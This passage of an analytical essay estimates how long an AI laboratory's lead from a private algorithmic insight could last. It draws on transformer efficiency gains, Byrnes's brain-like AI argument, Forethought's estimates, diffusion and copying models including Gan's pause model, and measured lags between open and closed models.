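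The largest measured gain from a single change is the transformer's, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts at 77x for the compute of 2017 and 352x for that of 2023. At 12x growth a year, even the higher estimate gives a lead of only 28 months, and a three-year lead would take a gain about five times larger. At 4x a year, a 77x gain lasts just over three years. At 50x a year, a 352x gain lasts only a year and a half.

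The shortfall looks smaller on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of 1,728x is only 1.7 times as large as one of 77x, and a gain of 250,000x is 2.9 times as large. A laboratory five years ahead would have found the equivalent of almost three advances the size of the transformer at once.

The years in this section are years of overall progress. The field's algorithms alone improve 2.83x a year, so an idea three years ahead of them is a 23-fold gain, but it gives a lead of only 15 months in overall progress.

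### The case against a multi-year insight

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson defended the idea of gradual progress in 2008, and Paul Christiano took over from him with the 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". Their best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to become far more capable than humans very quickly.

The case against a lead of several years is that most past insights were small, effective compute grows quickly anyway, and weaker versions of a big idea tend to appear before the full one.

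Nearly every refinement the MIT group tested gave less than a 2x gain. A laboratory would need about eleven twofold gains to reach 1,728x, even if they multiplied fully, and it would have to keep all of them secret. But we can't reliably predict the largest gain from the typical one. The transformer alone accounts for most of the progress the group measured over eleven years, and we can't estimate from one event of that size how often larger ones occur.

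Past gains may also be a poor guide because the size of a gain can depend on when researchers find it. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that is worth 3x if discovered today but 100x if discovered later, when training runs are larger. At 12x annual growth, the later discovery would give a lead of 22 months instead of five. Forethought thinks that growing compute opens up new pools of algorithms, and that later pools could differ enormously from earlier ones. It considers this only weak evidence against extrapolating from the past.

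The claim about fast growth holds as long as the follower keeps buying chips at the usual rate. If its compute grew only as fast as recent chip sales, G would be about 7x, and a three-year lead would require a gain of about 350x, almost exactly the figure extrapolated for the transformer. But progress might not slow that much. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

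Big insights also account for part of the usual growth. A rival without the transformer might have grown at about 6.4x a year, and a 352-fold gain is worth 38 months against that rival. By this calculation, the transformer could have given its inventors a lead of about three years if they had kept it secret until 2023 and nobody else had thought of it.

Partial versions are harder to test, but the transformer offers some evidence. Its 61-fold advantage over a 2014 translation system looks like a 20-month jump, but better systems had already made almost half of that progress by 2016.

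Gradualists generally expect a method with more potential to start out worse than the one it will replace, as early automobiles did next to horses. They expect it to improve faster and overtake the old method, with progress speeding up from there. Evolution gives another reason to expect partial versions, because it proceeds by small changes that mostly have to be useful on their own. The human brain therefore probably combines many ideas that each helped a little. But engineers who copied the brain could assemble the parts in a different order and might get nothing useful until they added the last one.

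When partial versions of an insight appear before the full one, they shorten a laboratory's lead only if rivals obtain them. Suppose a laboratory reaches a 1,728-fold gain through three 12-fold steps, one a year. If it keeps every step secret, it ends up 36 months ahead, just as it would after a single discovery of that size. If its rivals obtain each step before the next one arrives, its lead never exceeds 12 months.

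### Human learning as proof that better methods exist

Byrnes makes the opposing case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never be able to do things like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, would be able to.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has discovered yet.

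He guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If the comparison is with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new AI would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4 took 25,000 times as much. If Grok 4 can't do what the new AI could, the multiplier is at least 25,000, and the lead at 12x annual growth is at least four years.

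Byrnes does not defend the compute figure in the essay and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He also thinks that today's compute-performance curves would not apply to the new paradigm. If so, its advantage over the old methods can't be expressed as a finite compute multiplier, and the background growth that would otherwise greatly shorten a multi-year lead would not help a follower at all.

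Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, which supports the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, a baseball bat shape introduced in 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics has long gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that a short, elegant proof can still take a lot of work to find.

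The suitcase and the baseball bat are weak comparisons, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving them. The cortex is a better example. Researchers have studied it for decades and still disagree about how it works, so there is at least one powerful learning algorithm they haven't worked out despite a large effort.

Byrnes also answers the point about partial versions by arguing that early versions of a brain-like AI would be unimpressive, and that few people would pay attention to them while language models did everything better. As language models improved, these early versions would have to be even better to get noticed. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he expects brain-like AI to develop more like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples. Bringing AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human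 took a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that took very little more.

Byrnes expects that once the new AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would turn it into a superintelligence, meaning an AI that can work things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects this to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast supports.

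Critics reply that developers would use an early version instead of waiting for a complete one. They could combine it with imitation of human text, or make up for its inefficiency by running it on a huge cluster. AI that could automate much of AI research in a data centre would then arrive well before AI that could do so on a gaming card.

Byrnes argues that for progress to be gradual, some bottleneck would have to let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck could be. Efficiency is one candidate. Suppose an early version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same things. Closing that gap would take more than six years if software efficiency improved by 2.83x a year, and three years if it improved by 10x a year.

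Byrnes would object to that calculation because it uses rates from language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the new paradigm would not depend on training data, which has been a large source of improvement in language models. He also argues that researchers could test ideas much faster because the paradigm would need so little compute. Faster testing follows fairly naturally if he is right about the compute, but the whole argument then depends on his compute estimate, which is his least certain number.

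Progress can also jump when people discover a faster route late. While a new method is worse than the old one, few researchers work on it, so many easy improvements remain. Once it overtakes the old method, money and staff move to it and progress speeds up. This version of the argument requires only that developers have spent years on the slower route, not that intelligence has a simple core.

However, the speed-up would have to be large or last a long time to produce a multi-year lead. Suppose that the two methods are equally efficient on the day a laboratory switches, and that its effective compute then grows by 144x a year while everyone else's continues to grow by 12x. After a year of progress at double speed, the laboratory has 12 times as much effective compute as its rivals, which is a lead of one year. A three-year lead would take three years to build, and its rivals would have to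 ignore the new method all that time.

Human learning is good evidence that much more efficient methods are possible. It is much weaker evidence about how many separate discoveries lie between today's methods and the brain's. Even if the genome is as small as Byrnes's argument requires, it could easily encode twenty different innovations, each of which might be hard to find.

### How much room remains

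Forethought tried to estimate how much AI software could improve. It assumes that training an AI that can fully automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP, and it uses an estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human brain's lifetime of learning. If the AI and a human expert perform equally well for the compute they use while working, human learning is four orders of magnitude more efficient than the AI's training. Forethought calls this a toy calculation and widens the result to between two and six orders of magnitude.

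It then asks how far human learning is from the best possible, and lists the ways in which an AI could improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More training for a system the size of the brain | 10x to 100,000x |
| More of the training time spent on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Better-quality material | 3x to 300x |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3x to 100x |
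| Combining the best of the variation between humans | 3x to 10x |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination between copies | 3x to 10x |

Multiplying these gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10, because it finds 14 extremely high and suspects the list counts some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the previous step gives a total of 6 to 16. At 12x growth a year, the four orders of magnitude to human efficiency equal 3.7 years of progress, and the full range equals about 6 to 15 years.

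Most of Forethought's list is guesswork, though the largest entry has a calculation behind it. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections, and at one piece of information per second it receives about 10⁹ pieces in thirty years. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, it should receive two million times as many. But nobody knows whether a brain follows that rule, as Forethought acknowledges. For several other entries, Forethought gives a plausible reason and a range, and for two of these it says the size is hard to know.

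Forethought also gives reason to doubt the total. The largest improvement in training efficiency it found in Epoch AI's data was two orders of magnitude in three years, for reaching GPT-2's performance. It also cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a burst of software progress would last for more than one order of magnitude. But it thinks some of the gains in the table could exceed the top of their ranges.

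Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude covers only the room for improvement that will remain once AI has automated AI research. Developers will have used up some of today's easier improvements by then, so the distance from current methods to the limit should be larger.

Even with this much room for improvement, one insight might not capture all of it. The table combines gains from better data, better algorithms and better coordination, which would probably come from different discoveries. Some of these gains require no discovery. Developers already know how to train a network on far more data than a person ever sees, so any brain-like algorithm that could use the data would have that advantage.

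The four orders of magnitude between the AI and human learning are a better candidate for a single insight, since humans already learn that efficiently. The lead from one discovery depends on how the gain is divided among steps. If there are ten equal steps, each is worth 2.5x, or about four months. If one step provides 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which was the transformer's share of past progress, that step is worth about 760x, or 32 months, which is still less than three years. The next large gain may not be divided like the last one.

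Software could also advance by several years without any single large insight. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that, once AI has automated AI research, software alone will bring more than three years of overall progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will bring more than ten. In its model, better AI does more research, which produces better AI, so the gain comes from many improvements in quick succession.

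### A new paradigm on existing hardware

Large gains have usually taken time to arrive because compute had to grow first, but Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this would not delay a new paradigm. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of them scaling up. With a new paradigm, he writes, "we've already scaled up", so any large laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

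Alexander is answering people who think human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an *a* / (*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance that an equally important paradigm appears within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same chances correspond to about five and sixteen years. Each estimate is a rough guess from a single interval, and even an insight as large as the transformer would be too small for a three-year lead at 12x growth.

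Existing data centres affect how suddenly the gain from a new method arrives, though not how efficient the method is at a given scale. Suppose a small group trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and it performs as well as Grok 4, which took 1,000 times as much. A laboratory that already has Grok 4's compute could then run the new method at full scale. If the gain held up there, the laboratory's effective compute would rise 1,000-fold in a single training run, putting it 33 months ahead. Without the large data centres, it would have to build up to that advantage over several years.

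The jump would be larger if the gain grew with compute. In the earlier example, a method breaks even at 10¹⁸ FLOP and then improves on the old one as quickly as the transformer did in small experiments. At the compute of Grok 4, it would be about 4,200 times as efficient, equal to 40 months of progress. This estimate extrapolates across more than eight orders of magnitude, and a similar extrapolation for the transformer gave gains about eight times too high. Dividing by eight leaves 530 times, or 30 months. The method would already stand out at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a jump this large could happen only if every laboratory had missed it in small tests.

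Alexander does not predict a jump. He expects large laboratories to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from the same point at about the same rate. The laboratory that first finds a working method would be ahead by only those few months.

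His account fits how a large laboratory decides what to train next, but it leaves out researchers who are working on other paradigms while language models still improve. Byrnes thinks the dangerous work is happening among these researchers, who test ideas on small models and publish them. If one of these ideas suddenly started to work, existing compute would make progress abrupt instead of gradual.

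Scaling up could also go less smoothly than Alexander expects, especially if AI systems do much of the research by then. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "paradigm tax". Today's AI systems understand the transformer because they have trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. No such material exists for a newly invented method, and AI systems need much more data than a human to learn something new. So they might be as good as human researchers at improving transformers but worse at improving whatever replaces them.

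Developers could offset the tax by generating large amounts of practice material or by making AI learn from fewer examples, and Forethought does not expect the tax to stop progress. But offsetting it would take time, and a follower that still used transformers would not face the tax while it caught up.

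## How the lead shrinks as the idea spreads

The calculations so far assume that a follower has to do without the leader's method, but few followers have to for long. Researchers talk to friends at other laboratories or take jobs there, and a rival that hears of a breakthrough can often reconstruct it from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too.

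### A single copying delay

The simplest assumption is that a rival gets the whole method at once, after a copying delay of τ months. The delay runs from the leader's first use of the method to the rival's use at a comparable scale. If the two laboratories have the same chips, the gap stays at ln k for τ months and then falls to zero.

The follower can reach the leader's level at the jump by growing for ln k / g or by copying after τ. Whichever comes first ends the leader's exclusive use of that level:

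exclusive use = the shorter of ln k / g and τ

A hundredfold gain is worth 22 months at 12x growth a year. If a rival copies it after six months, the leader is alone at the level it jumped to for only those six months. Its lead stays at 22 months until the rival copies the gain, then drops to zero.

At this growth rate, a follower's effective compute rises 3.5-fold in six months without any copying. If copying takes six months, any gain above 3.5x gives the leader six months of exclusive use. A thousandfold gain puts the leader much further ahead than a tenfold gain does, but for no longer. If the gain is below 3.5x, ordinary growth brings the follower to the level the leader first reached with the gain before the copy arrives. The threshold is 2x in the slow case and 7x in the fast case.

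The copying delay can't fall to zero, because the rival has to train a new model with the method. Epoch AI assumes about three months for the training run, plus the time needed to find out what works. A follower growing at 12x a year gains a factor of 1.9 in three months. Most single refinements of the transformer gave less than that, so copying them would not have helped a rival reach the leader's old level sooner, even if it had learned of them at once.

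### How long copying has taken

Reasoning models are the best-known recent case. OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed four months later, according to the forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. If the gain from reasoning was tenfold, ordinary growth would have taken 11 months to match it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

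Anthropic may have been much faster than DeepSeek. Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the delay from first use was longer than two weeks for Anthropic and longer than four months for DeepSeek.

Open models took longer to match GPT-4, needing more than a year until Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. This is probably because GPT-4 needed a great deal of compute, which a rival can't copy, while o1 mainly needed a new kind of training on top of an existing model. By Amodei's account in January 2025, this method spread fast partly because it was new and still cheap to use. Laboratories were spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained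 model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more.

A copy can also be incomplete. Academic researchers imitated AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. They knew only the outline of its design, because DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day their program, RoseTTAFold, came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, though RoseTTAFold may have used only half the training compute.

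If a rival copies the idea only partially, the leader keeps part of its lead. For example, if the leader gets a hundredfold gain and the rival gets a 25-fold gain, the leader keeps a fourfold advantage, worth almost seven months at 12x growth a year.

### A gap that closes gradually

Methods often spread in pieces. A rival might learn the general idea from a talk, hire someone who knows the settings, and find the remaining tricks by experiment. A gradual model assumes that diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The gap after t months is then ln k × e^(−δt), and dividing by the follower's growth rate gives the lead:

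lead = (ln k / g) × e^(−δt)

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a δ of 10.6% a month in its economic model of a pause in AI development, and the examples below use the same rate. At that rate, diffusion halves the gap every 6.5 months. A tenfold gain gives a lead of 11 months at first, which shrinks to about six months after half a year, three months after a year, and less than one month after two years.

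These figures compare the follower with the leader's current level, which keeps rising. The follower reaches the level the jump gave the leader when its ordinary growth has closed the part of the gap that diffusion hasn't. This happens when t = (ln k / g) × e^(−δt). The table shows how many months of exclusive use the leader gets at 12x growth a year.

| Efficiency multiplier (k) | No copying | Complete copy after 6 months | Gradual diffusion at 10.6% a month |
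|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.4 | 6.0 | 10.7 |

Diffusion barely shortens the exclusive time from a twofold gain, but it cuts the exclusive time from a thousandfold gain by about two thirds. Squaring the multiplier also no longer doubles the exclusive time. Going from 10x to 100x adds less than three months, because a larger gain takes longer to outgrow and the idea has more time to spread.

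### A steady supply of private insights

A leading laboratory doesn't stop after one discovery. Suppose it keeps finding improvements that its rivals lack, and these raise its rate of progress by r, measured in the logarithm of effective compute per month. The gap grows by r each month and diffusion removes δ times the gap. When the two are equal, the gap stays where it is, at

settled gap = r / δ

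If the leader's private improvements together double efficiency each year, they add 3.3 months of lead a year. Without diffusion, the leader would be almost 17 months ahead after five years. With diffusion at δ = 10.6%, the lead levels off at 2.6 months. If the private improvements instead raised efficiency tenfold each year, the lead would level off at just under nine months at the same δ.

A fixed copying delay of τ months gives a similar result, because the leader is then ahead by whatever it discovered in the last τ months. The two models give the same settled lead if τ equals 1/δ, which is 9.4 months at this rate.

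A laboratory that progresses in many small steps therefore can't count all its past improvements toward its lead. About thirteen improvements of 1.2x equal one tenfold gain, but they give the laboratory a tenfold advantage only if it finds all of them before its rivals learn the earliest ones. Its lead depends on how fast it finds new improvements and how fast they leak. Halving the rate at which they leak has the same effect as doubling the rate at which the laboratory finds them.

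### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a different situation, in which the leader stops. The model has two countries, and a government that restrains its own laboratories wants to know how long it can wait before the other country catches up. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap D each month. Its total speed is

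a + δD

While the leader is moving, a follower that keeps pace stays D behind. Its raw lag is the gap divided by its current speed, D / (a + δD). When the leader halts, the follower starts to close the gap and diffusion weakens, because less and less is left to learn. At the end, the follower has only its own research. For a constant a, Gan derives the catch-up time as

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δD / a

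Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the time of the halt. The catch-up time roughly equals the raw lag if u is close to zero, but it can be several times as long if diffusion provides most of the follower's speed.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. If the follower's own research continues at a constant rate, catching up in 12 months requires a u of about 3.9, which means diffusion provides 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

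A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely. If it moves at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a) / δ, the same formula as for a steady supply of insights. The follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow down a lot without being overtaken.

The catch-up time can shrink even when the capability gap doesn't. If both countries pause but keep installing chips, the added compute lets one that secretly restarts catch up faster. It takes 8.6 months instead of 12 if it restarts after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarts after two.

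Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the whole baseline illustrative. The 10.6% is the value of δ that makes the model fit them, so none of these numbers is a measurement. The fit is also sensitive to the raw lag. With the same 12-month catch-up, diffusion would provide 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lag were four months instead of six, and 58% if it were eight.

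Gan's capability index also differs from the logarithm of effective compute. It runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 15 months to cover the first half of the index and three months to cover the second. Closing 10.6% of a gap on that scale isn't the same as closing 10.6% of a gap in effective compute, so the earlier examples use that rate only for convenience.

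In the reference case, diffusion could not account for 80% of a follower's growth. Physical compute grows 4.1x a year, which is 57% of total growth on a logarithmic scale, and a follower has to buy its own chips. Even if all its software progress came from the leader, diffusion would provide at most 43% of its growth. By Gan's constant-speed formula, a follower with a six-month lag would then take just under eight months to catch up, instead of the 12 months implied by an 80% share. Diffusion therefore still makes the catch-up time longer than the lag, but by much less, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

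### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how far followers lag by comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Closed models have led for years, and many of the best open ones come from Chinese companies with less compute.

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model can score slightly lower and still count as having caught up. If its estimated score must be strictly higher than the leading model's, the average lag is six months. An earlier analysis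 using the more lenient test found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on computer security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models from 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

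AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

More recent figures are at the longer end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on computer security in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. A month earlier, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

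The table converts each lag into an efficiency multiplier with k = G^n, where n is the lag in years and G is 12.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, general index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | 1.9x |
| Open models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 | 2.3x |
| The same with the stricter test | 6 | 3.5x |
| Open models, computer security, 2025 | 6 to 10 | 3.5x to 7.9x |
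| Open models, computer security, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | 2.3x to 4.3x |
| Open models, computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 3.5x to 4.3x |
| Open models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 | 4.3x |
| DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024, according to Amodei | 7 to 10 | 4.3x to 7.9x |

A lag of four months therefore means the follower has a bit less than half the leader's effective compute. With the same lag, the leader has 1.6 times the follower's effective compute in the slow case and 3.7 times in the fast case. These multipliers are the total difference between two groups of laboratories, whatever caused it, and not the effect of any particular secret the leader holds.

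These lag estimates may be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also thinks that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to well-known tests. If the four months should be nearly eight, the equivalent multiplier is about 5x instead of 2.3x. However, to keep the questions secret from the developer, people who run private tests often send them to independent hosting companies, which may run the open models badly, and this could explain part of the extra gap.

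Unlike a lead, a lag is also backward-looking, because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In an example from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. If the leaders have just made a large jump, the lag can look short even though the follower still has a long way to go.

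### Why DeepSeek's low cost was on trend

People can easily mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough, as many did with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and many people concluded that it had done for a few million dollars what had cost American companies billions. Amodei replied that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model, for a few tens of millions.

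He estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should have cost three to four times less. DeepSeek-V3 was also about a factor of 2 behind those models. Multiplying the two factors gives about eight, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have been on trend even if it had cost an eighth as much as they did.

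The low price was therefore poor evidence of a large private insight. Amodei credited DeepSeek with real innovations, mainly in engineering, and expected other laboratories to adopt any they didn't already have. But he thought American companies would reach similar costs through their own progress, not by copying DeepSeek. A follower can match an old model cheaply without learning anything from the leader.

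At 12x growth a year, the factor of 2 adds 3.3 months to DeepSeek's lag of 7 to 10 months, for a total of 10 to 13 months.

### What else goes into a lag

It would be convenient to read the rate of diffusion off these lags, but they mix it with at least three other things.

One is compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together. Diffusion can close the part of a gap that comes from methods, but not the part that comes from chips. With diffusion added to the earlier formula for unequal compute, the lead after t months is

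lead = (ln k × e^(−δt) + ln(C_L / C_F)) / g

where C_L and C_F are the physical training compute of the leader and the follower. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, it stays 11 months behind even after it has copied everything. Copying also works in both directions. Leading laboratories read what open developers publish, and if both sides adopt each other's ideas, the tenfold difference in compute remains.

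Amodei guessed that the major American laboratories had 2 to 3 times as many chips as DeepSeek. At 12x growth per year, that difference alone amounts to 3.3 to 5.3 months, around half of the 7 to 10 months.

Open models today are closer to the frontier than their compute would suggest. If their developers had a tenth of the leaders' training compute, a lag of four to seven months would mean they got 2.3 to 4.4 times as much out of each operation as the leaders did. The tenfold difference is in total spending, though, and the largest training runs may differ by less. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about eleven times the training compute, according to an estimate Epoch AI calls speculative.

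Distillation from rivals' models probably explains part of that efficiency, because it gives a follower some of the leader's capabilities without the leader's methods. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each had 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 100 billion. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models.

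Such transfers work less well for smaller models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored about 80%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and a copy with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that training on rivals' outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. He adds that copied models may do well mainly on the tests their developers had in mind, and that reasoning across many kinds of task still requires a laboratory to run its own large-scale training by trial and error.

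Release dates also distort the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 six months later, in December, but according to Amodei they were trained further apart than that. If closed laboratories hold a finished model back for three months while open developers publish theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months corresponds to a real lag of seven, and the equivalent multiplier is 4.3x instead of 2.3x.

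Even without these problems, a stable lag wouldn't be enough to determine δ. In the model with a steady supply of insights, the settled lead depends on the leader's extra progress divided by δ, so slow diffusion from a slightly faster leader can produce the same lag as fast diffusion from a much faster one. If δ is 10.6%, a constant four-month lag means that the leader would pull away by a factor of 2.9 a year without diffusion. If δ is half as large, the same lag implies a factor of only 1.7.

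### Whether data spreads more easily than technique

Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that the short lags show models have improved mainly because laboratories train them on more and better data. Hundreds of experts may write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. He also counts trial-and-error training as a way of producing data, because a laboratory spends compute on finding correct solutions and then trains the model to predict them.

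Data of this kind is expensive to make but easy to copy, since a rival can get much of it by querying the finished model. Queries don't reveal training settings or small changes to a network's design. Patel cites Epoch AI's figure of a four-month lag and reasons that if these harder-to-copy techniques were behind most of the progress, laggards would find it harder to catch up than they do.

The controlled experiment described earlier supports his premise, since six years of better data saved more compute in it than six years of better recipes. The premise also fits the spending of followers like MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. That would be strange if they could simply adopt the leaders' techniques.

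But a short lag is weak evidence for his conclusion, because techniques have other ways of spreading. Researchers take them to new employers, and companies such as DeepSeek publish many of theirs. Reasoning training, for example, was a technique that rivals reproduced within months. A four-month lag could mean that progress comes from data, or that techniques also spread quickly. If open models really do much worse on private tests, some of their copied abilities may also be less general than those of the leading models.

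If Patel is right, a single δ is too simple. Suppose half of a tenfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from data and half from technique, and that diffusion halves the data part every three months and the technique part every 12. (These half-lives are invented for the example.) After a year, the lead falls from 11 months to about three, the same as with a single δ of 10.6%, but nearly all of what remains comes from technique. After two years, the lead is 1.4 months, compared with 0.9 under the single δ, so a laboratory with a secret technique would keep a small advantage for longer than the single δ predicts.

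### What secrecy can add

Laboratories now have more reason to keep a discovery like the transformer to themselves than Google had when it published the design in 2017. Epoch AI points out that a leading laboratory could also protect its capabilities by reserving its most powerful models for itself or selected customers, which would prevent rivals from training on those models' outputs. The leading laboratories already withhold some of their best models.

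A year after a tenfold gain, halving δ from 10.6% to 5.3% would leave a lead of six months instead of three. Halving the rate of diffusion has a smaller effect in Gan's model, lengthening the follower's catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, because the last part of it depends on the follower's own research. Slowing that research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 13.5.

Secrecy can also lengthen a lead because a follower with fewer published ideas to use grows more slowly. Suppose secrecy halves δ and also reduces the follower's growth to 7x a year. A tenfold gain then starts as a 14-month lead, and 7.5 months remain after a year, more than twice as much as in the reference case. A leader that also depends on published ideas would slow down too, but that wouldn't shorten its lead in months.

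The observed lags don't show whether secrecy is already slowing the spread of ideas. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew from three months to four, which would fit slower diffusion, but on AISI's computer security tests it shrank. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 on attack tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, but the growing difference in compute could cause that even if ideas spread as fast as before.

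The comparison between open and closed models may also become a less useful measure of how fast ideas spread. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to publish its own. If a strong developer stops releasing its weights, the best open model will be further behind even if ideas spread as fast as before.

Secrecy is also hard to keep up. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but rivals still had reasoning models within months. They learned from the announcement alone that the approach worked. A laboratory that wanted to conceal even that would have to hide the model as well as the method, so it would earn nothing from customers while its lead lasted.
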